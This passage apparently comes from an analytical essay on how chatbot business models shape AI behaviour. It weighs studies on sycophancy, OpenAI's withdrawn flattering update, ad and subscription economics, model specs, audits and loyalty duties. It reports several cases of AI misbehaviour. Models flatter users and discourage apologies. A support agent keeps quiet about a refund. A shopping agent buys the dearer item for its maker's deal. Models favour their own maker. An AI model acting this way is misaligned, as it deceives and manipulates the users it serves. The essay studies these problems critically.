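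Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic version. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task, though chance could explain that last difference. These effects are tiny, and model quality mattered more. People were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o.

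### How both results could be right

The two sets of experiments had different comparison groups. In the conversations about real disputes, Cheng and colleagues told the critical AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People who talked to the validating AI were less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the critical one, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. But neither set of experiments included a group without an AI.

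Suppose willingness to apologise averaged 4.4 with the validating AI and 4.9 with the critical one. If people would have scored 4.2 without AI, both chatbots made them more willing to apologise. If they would have scored 4.6, the validating AI made them less willing. The results fit either possibility. Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without AI, but no chatbot that told people they were wrong.

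What people seem to prefer also depends on the options they are given. In one case they chose between approval and condemnation, and in the other between a fairly agreeable chatbot and an even more agreeable one. Both results make sense if most people like moderate agreement and dislike gushing. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's models may already be close to the level of agreement that users like best. If so, a company would gain little from more flattery but might lose users by offering less.

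That would do little to help someone in a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that commercial models endorsed people's actions about as often as their own validating AI did, so the level of agreement that users like may already discourage some people from apologising.

The tasks differed too. Someone who has wronged a friend has more of a self-image to protect than someone estimating a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann included moral decisions and found about as much convergence in those, but nobody had to admit hurting someone they knew. A chatbot is also less able to correct people about a private quarrel, because it is given only one side. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the validating AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than the critical one did.

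The studies' relevance to revenue depends mostly on what they measured. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded actual decisions, many of them for small sums of money, and gave some participants the chatbot they chose. Neither study followed people long enough to learn whether they apologised, kept using the chatbot or paid for it.

The studies do agree that making a chatbot more sycophantic moves people towards the view they started with, even if an ordinary chatbot moves them away from it overall.

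### Has the market produced more flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in models' sycophancy since 2024, although competition that rewarded ever more flattery should have produced one. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more points for the user's leaning than against it, but the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment was more sycophantic than any model on the market.

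This is good evidence against a general race towards flattery. But it covers only first replies, so it can't show how a chatbot behaves after hours of conversation. The researchers also gave all the models the same instructions, so it can't capture the effect of a companion app's own instructions. It would probably miss an update like HH, too, which was the default for only a few days.

An average preference can hide a group of users who strongly want validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many people found the chatbot's praise irritating, and some tried to stop it with instructions. Others, including people who were isolated or dealing with trauma or mental illness, sought it out because it comforted them. A few compared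 their attachment to an addiction.

People also don't always notice flattery. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral answers. Participants often took flattery for ordinary politeness, and a minority preferred manipulative answers that they found comforting or entertaining. Neither study used a representative sample, so they don't show how large this group is. But OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 suggests that it is large or vocal enough to influence a company.

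### Taste, accident or strategy?

Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that a language model has no interests to advance, so it does not flatter people in order to keep them. They would call the model complacent and keep the word "sycophantic" for people. They also make a useful distinction between developers who accidentally train a model to agree and developers who encourage agreement because it retains users, although the model could behave identically in both cases.

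The simplest explanation for sycophancy is that people rate agreeable answers higher. Any developer that trains on ratings would therefore produce a somewhat sycophantic model, however it makes its money. The survey of 102 models fits this explanation well, since it found sycophancy at companies with very different businesses. But ratings from paid raters should do less damage than ratings from users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can't learn to exploit that person's particular weaknesses.

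Training can also unintentionally amplify this taste, as OpenAI says happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not checked whether its combined changes would produce it.

Proving that a company flattered users for money would require evidence that it knew about the flattery and kept it because of the revenue. Chai openly pursued engagement, but there is no sign that it aimed for flattery. OpenAI's release of HH comes closer to meeting this standard, since staff had warned about the model's tone and the usage figures favoured the model. But OpenAI withdrew HH within days, when complaints made the problem obvious.

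Ignorance is a weaker defence for OpenAI's later decisions, because by October 2025 the company knew that validation could harm some people. It was trying both to protect them and to win back users who missed the old chatbot. The friendlier personality was not necessarily a return to sycophancy, because a chatbot can be warm and still tell someone they are wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imagined disputes, whether people thought they were in the right depended on whether the AI took their side, not on how friendly its style was.

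The explanations could all be true. Raters' preferences could create the tendency, careless training could strengthen it, and revenue would then give the company a reason not to correct it. The evidence for revenue's role is the weakest, because it rests mainly on what a few employees told reporters about one company.

### What is an extra hour worth?

Companies would value longer conversations differently depending on how they charge. Suppose someone spends an extra hour with a chatbot, which writes 30 answers of 300 tokens each at a total computing cost of 4 cents. These figures are invented.

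| Form of revenue | Extra income | Immediate profit |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising: ten adverts at one cent a view | 10 cents | 6 cents |
| Per token: $10 per million tokens written | 9 cents | 5 cents |
| Subscription: $20 a month | None | −4 cents |

A company that shows adverts in its chatbot earns more when people spend longer using it, whether they are learning Spanish or being flattered about their business plan. Social networks have the same incentive, and it is the strongest reason to worry about adverts in chatbots.

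With per-token billing, the person in the conversation usually isn't the one who pays. If a companion app rents its model from a developer, the app's owner pays the developer 9 cents for the extra hour. The developer would therefore gain from a companion that discourages users from leaving, but the app's owner would gain only if the extra time led to enough advertising, purchases or renewals to cover the bill.

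Under a subscription, an extra hour of use costs the company money and brings in revenue only if it makes the customer more likely to stay. At $20 a month, the hour covers its cost if it raises the chance of one more renewal by more than 0.2 percentage points. The ideal subscriber comes back often, uses little computing and would hate to lose the chatbot. Flattery might help create that attachment, but making people feel guilty for ending a conversation probably wouldn't if it keeps them for ten minutes and then drives them to cancel.

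Chai's results show how this could affect the choice of a training signal. A subscription business that cared only about how many users stayed for a month would choose to predict whether users accept an answer, which raised that number by 24.7%, over whether they keep talking, which raised it by 12.1%. An advertising business cares about total use, which is roughly conversation length multiplied by the share of users who stay, if those who stay start equally many conversations. By that measure, predicting whether users keep talking does better (+39%, compared with +29%). But both businesses would do best by predicting the two together, which raises total use by 52%, so their interests differ less than the value of a single hour of use suggests.

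The difference is greater for the heaviest users. If 2% of people talked to a chatbot for four hours a day and everyone else for 15 minutes, the 2% would account for about a quarter of all the time spent. They would bring in about a quarter of the advertising revenue but only 2% of the subscription fees. If their use were expensive enough, they would cost a subscription business far more than they paid. An advertising business would want to keep them talking, while a subscription business might prefer to limit their use.

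The heaviest users may be the people most at risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't establish that ChatGPT harmed them, since unhappy people may use chatbots more.

Immediate profit can't explain the release of HH. ChatGPT carried no adverts in April 2025, so an extra hour of use by a free user only cost OpenAI money. The company still wanted more people to come back, because some would become subscribers and because investors were paying for growth. Since OpenAI began testing adverts in early 2026, an extra hour of use by a free user who sees them has also brought in money immediately.

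## What can keep revenue from bending a model's behaviour?

Revenue can influence a model's behaviour through managers' targets, training rewards, release decisions and instructions. Each safeguard blocks only some of these routes, so a company could apply one perfectly and revenue could still influence the model through another.

### Written rules for models

Large developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section called "No other objectives" to its document, the *Model Spec*, in September 2025. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) forbids models from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI or any other maker of language models. This rule has the highest of five levels of authority, so no later instruction can override it, even one from OpenAI.

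In one of the document's examples, a user on ChatGPT's free plan who is short of money and mostly needs quick coding hints and help with emails wonders whether to upgrade. A good answer compares the plans and suggests the free one may be enough, while an answer that pushes the paid plan breaks the rule. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and its summaries of the changes list none to this section.

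The rule is about the goals a model pursues, but a model that isn't pursuing revenue can still flatter people because its training rewarded flattery. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) partly covers this gap by saying that OpenAI intends, in training, to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI itself decides which time on the site benefits users, and it misjudged this with GPT-4o.

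A larger gap is that the rule covers OpenAI's revenue but not the revenue of businesses that rent the model. In another example, a shop's agent may steer customers towards the shop's own products. OpenAI gives these businesses wide latitude, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules will lose out to competitors. Models should be truthful by default, but a business can override some defaults with explicit instructions, within OpenAI's usage policies. The revenue rule would therefore do little to protect the shopper with the split boots.

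In the January 2026 version of its equivalent document, Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to value the company's commercial success for its own sake, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about the user would be. Businesses may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. That should protect the shopper better, although it is unclear whether Claude would be working against her by keeping quiet about her refund.

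In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Yuval Shany asks how Claude's loyalty to Anthropic will affect users who want to compare it with competitors. Finke and Casper partly answer this in their study of bad news about AI companies, where they found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models each had a small bias in favour of their own maker.

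OpenAI has measured how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts covering 225 parts of the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was at least 6. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

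Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for the revenue rule, and fewer than three prompts per part are too few to find occasional failures. A model that broke a rule in one conversation out of ten would have a 73% chance of passing three tests. The prompts were also simple, everyday requests, not attempts to make the model break the rules.

### Promises about advertising

Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of adverts. In *Claude is a space to think*, it argues that even adverts kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to maximise how long people stay and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be short. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes the pledge as ruling out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that users didn't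 ask for. Excluding adverts removes one source of pressure, but subscriptions still reward return visits and token billing still rewards length.

OpenAI shows adverts to some users of ChatGPT's free tier and cheap Go plan, but promises that the revenue won't influence ChatGPT's answers. It says it optimises them for what is most helpful. Free users can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI's *Ad policies* limited the first adverts mainly to categories such as household goods, travel and education. This excluded payday loans, but the company says the categories may expand.

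The clearest breach of OpenAI's promise would be for a shoe company to pay for adverts and for ChatGPT then to recommend its boots more often. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities, for the same user and the same question:

influence = *P*(recommendation with the commercial arrangement) − *P*(recommendation without it)

If ChatGPT recommended the boots in 26% of answers with the arrangement and 20% without it, the influence would be 6 percentage points. An outsider could try to measure this by comparing free accounts with paid ones, but the two may use different models. OpenAI could measure it better by switching adverts off for a random group of free users.

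Even that test would miss any influence that came through training. If OpenAI had trained the model on clicks, both groups would be using the same altered model, and the measured difference could be zero. The right comparison would be with a model trained without the clicks, which only OpenAI could produce.

The way OpenAI charges advertisers makes clicks more tempting to use as a reward. Benji Shomair, who runs the company's efforts to make money from ChatGPT, described the first 19 weeks of adverts in The Media Leader's *OpenAI wants $100bn of ad revenue. But it can't 'guarantee' brand safety* (2026). In that time, OpenAI moved from charging per thousand views to charging per click. Under per-click pricing, a long conversation earns nothing extra unless someone clicks, so the valuable conversations are those that leave people wanting to buy.

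Suppose someone asks how to stop a door squeaking. Rubbing candle wax on the hinge costs almost nothing, but advice to buy a lubricant is more likely to lead to a click on an advert. A model trained on clicks could learn to prefer the second answer without favouring any particular advertiser. Training it that way would break OpenAI's promise to optimise for helpfulness. But if OpenAI chose between models by how often people came back, as it reportedly did with HH, it could plausibly argue that it had kept the promise, because people return to a helpful product.

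Companies can also change their position on advertising. Sam Altman called the combination of adverts and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). OpenAI changed course after internal documents projected heavy losses. According to the trade publication Communicate, former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig has warned that commercial pressure could wear down the early safeguards, as she thinks happened at Facebook. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, offers a cynical reading of OpenAI's claim that adverts widen access, in which "access" means attracting more users and showing them more adverts.

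Still, breaking a promise is more expensive when the promise is public, because the company can be sued for misleading the public, as Meta was in New Mexico.

### Keeping the bill away from the reward

The NYU Stern centre proposes strictly separating the teams that optimise adverts from those that shape the model's behaviour. In practice, the people who design rewards or approve releases would not see how many clicks, fees or renewals each version brought in.

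Investment banks have tried something similar. In 2003, ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion after American regulators accused them of letting their search for banking business influence their analysts' advice on shares. They also had to stop investment bankers from influencing what analysts earned or which companies they covered. This separation seems to have worked only in part. The economist Ohad Kadan and colleagues later found that analysts whose banks had done business with a company were no longer more likely than others to be optimistic about its shares, but were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations.

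Separating model training from billing data would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing HH, because thumbs-up ratings and return visits aren't billing data. OpenAI also overruled the staff who objected to HH, so a company that wanted separation to work would need to give the power to block a release to someone whose pay didn't depend on growth.

A support vendor has a harder task because its buyers want resolutions, and it can't ignore them. It could train on resolutions that someone has confirmed and leave out those it billed for without confirmation. Outsiders can't see whether a company does this, so they would have to trust the company or have an auditor check.

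### Finding out what happened to the user

Better measures help when a company mistakes a proxy for a good result. In customer support, someone could check two weeks later whether the refund had arrived and whether the shopper had written again on any channel, and ask her whether the problem was solved. With a random sample of 200 silent conversations, the company could estimate a failure rate of 20% to within about 5.5 percentage points either way.

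That margin holds only if everyone answers. If only 60 of the 200 people reply and 12 of them report a failure, the failure rate is 20% among those who replied but could be anywhere from 6% to 76% among all 200. Payment records and repeat contacts would narrow that range because they don't depend on replies. Follow-up questions also work only for what users can judge. The shopper knows whether she got her money, but someone who asked about a symptom may never learn whether the answer was right.

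Who pays the person doing the checking matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often falsely reported that a factory met the legal limit. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. The auditors became 80% less likely to make such false reports, and the factories polluted less.

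AI vendors could pay into a similar fund. Zendesk's current check has none of these protections, since Zendesk runs it on its own bills. To find out whether revenue had affected training, auditors would need to see transcripts, what the company rewarded, and how it chose between versions in its A/B tests.

### Should an AI owe its user loyalty?

Lawyers and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests before their own. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that chatbots should meet a similar standard because they present themselves as trusted advisers and learn intimate details about people. For example, a chatbot funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding to a user who asked about small-business loans. Chatbot companies could still try to increase engagement, but not at the user's expense.

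Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it at one seller for $425 and at another for $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai argue that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless isn't enough to prevent it. The agent did what she asked and stayed within her budget, and she may never learn about the cheaper offer.

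One objection is that software is a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a tool. Erickson replies convincingly that the duty could fall on the companies that make and deploy the chatbot. He answers the complaint that the duty is impractical by pointing out that law firms and medical practices manage it. But a lawyer can turn away a client whose opponent the firm already represents, whereas a chatbot may advise a landlord and a tenant about the same dispute within an hour.

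Others worry that a loyal chatbot would be overprotective and refuse to discuss vaping, for example. Erickson thinks the chatbot should usually warn people and then give them the information, but concedes that it will be hard to decide when to withhold it. He also relies partly on disclosing conflicts of interest, but disclosure made advice worse in some experiments with people.

The main difficulty with a support agent is deciding whom it should be loyal to. In law, agents owe loyalty to whoever they act for, which here is the shop. A strict duty of loyalty might even require the agent to offer the voucher, as long as doing so broke no other law. Loyalty to the user makes most sense for an assistant that she chose to act for her. When she deals with the other side's agent, rules against deception are more useful than a duty of loyalty.

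Those rules already exist. American law bans deceptive business practices, and under federal guidance, people who endorse a product should disclose that they are paid. European law forbids companies to mislead consumers about their rights and requires search services to say when a seller has paid for a higher ranking. Since April 2025, Britain's competition regulator has been able to fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court.

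An agent that told the shopper she had no right to a refund would clearly be misleading her. Offering her a voucher without mentioning the refund would be less clearly illegal. European law also covers misleading omissions, but a regulator would have to show that the missing fact was likely to change an average customer's decision. The EU's AI Act has also banned some manipulative AI techniques since February 2025, but only those that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and losing $90 probably doesn't qualify.

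Laws on companion chatbots took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and both have rules on telling users that they are talking to software. In California, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. An early draft of the California bill would have required companies to take steps to prevent chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement. The California law therefore limits some of the harm from heavy use but does not remove any incentive companies have to encourage it. It also exempts bots used only for customer service.

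### Who can overrule the shareholders?

Ownership matters earlier, when investors press managers for more revenue. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, but its public shareholders have almost no control. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of the company's filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote.

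This arrangement lets Anthropic turn down advertising revenue even if most investors want it. But the company still needs money because training models is expensive, and the arrangement protects the founders from shareholders with good objections as well as from greedy ones. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of the votes at Meta, which let him accept less time spent on Facebook in 2018 but also let him resist extending a fix that might have lowered engagement in 2020.

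Outsiders therefore need to be able to see what the founders and trustees do. Anthropic assesses its own progress in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to repeat every year, and the trust adds a commentary. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". None of the report's five main headings is about whether revenue affects how Claude treats its users. A yearly audit of that question, published in full, would let outsiders provide some of the scrutiny that shareholders can't enforce.

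### When customers can leave

Competition costs a company customers only over faults that those customers notice. Suppose a chatbot earns a $4 commission by steering a subscriber to the wrong shoes. If she notices and cancels, the company loses a year of $20 monthly payments, or $240. Steering is profitable as long as fewer than one in 60 of the subscribers steered this way notices and cancels.

Users can easily miss some faults. OpenAI reports that in January 2026 it accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 thought on its "Extended" setting, and that it restored the setting 25 days later. People who had asked for more reasoning got less than before, and they couldn't tell from an answer alone. Customers can also push a company in the wrong direction, as when some ChatGPT users complained that the less flattering GPT-5 was cold.

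The shopper has even less power over the support vendor, which loses money only if her complaint reaches the shop and the shop cares. She could protect herself by asking the agent to list every option in a neutral table, but few people returning boots would think to do that.

### A contract for the shop and the shopper

A shop and a vendor could combine several of these safeguards in one contract. An invented version has six terms:

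1. The agent must tell shoppers what the shop's terms entitle them to before it offers anything else.
2. The vendor earns $1 for each problem the agent solves and 50 cents for each one it hands to a human.
3. The vendor loses the $1 if the shopper returns about the same problem within 14 days, on any channel.
4. An independent auditor, paid a flat fee, checks a random sample of silent conversations against refund records and contacts the shoppers. The vendor's whole bill then falls in line with the failure rate in the sample.
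5. The vendor trains its model on confirmed solutions, never on billing records.
6. Shoppers can enforce the first term themselves.

The payment terms can be tested on the two policies from the earlier example. Out of 1,000 conversations, policy A solves 600, silently loses 100 and hands over 300, while policy B solves 580, silently loses 170 and hands over 250.

| What the vendor earns | Policy A | Policy B |
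|---|---|---|
| $1 for every apparent resolution | $700 | $750 |
| The same, plus 50 cents per handover | $850 | $875 |
| The same, if checks catch half of the silent failures | $800 | $790 |

Let *h* be the handover fee in dollars and *c* the share of silent failures that the checks catch. The vendor earns more from A, the better policy for shoppers, if

20 + 50*h* > 70(1 − *c*).

A handover fee of 50 cents therefore halves the share of silent failures that the checks must catch, from about 71% to about 36%.

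The handover fee must not be so high that the agent stops trying. If an attempt costs the vendor 10 cents and the agent hands over whatever it can't solve, trying first is more profitable whenever the chance of success is above 20%. The fee can also make bluffing less profitable than handing over. Suppose a wrong but plausible answer costs the vendor 2 cents, 30% of people silently give up after reading it, and the rest go to a human. If the checks catch half of the cases where people gave up, the vendor earns an average of 48 cents from the wrong answer, compared with 50 cents from an immediate handover.

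For this protection, the shop pays $800 under policy A instead of $700, plus the auditor's fee. Auditing 200 conversations a month at $5 each would add $1,000, which is little for a retailer with a million conversations but far too much for a shop with a thousand. Small shops would do better to share one audit of the vendor's agent and publish the result, which would also help other buyers compare vendors.

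None of the payment terms deals with the voucher, since the vendor earns its $1 either way and the shopper may be too pleased with the voucher to report a failure. Only the first term protects her. The auditor can test it by posing as a customer with split boots and recording whether the agent mentions the refund. If the agent doesn't mention it, the sixth term lets the shopper claim the other $90. Since 1999, English law has allowed people to enforce a contract they aren't party to, provided the contract gives them that right.

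A shop that values its regular customers might agree to all six terms, particularly if it could advertise that it had. A shop that hopes to save $90 on every pair of faulty boots would strike out the first and last terms, and its customers would have to rely on consumer law.
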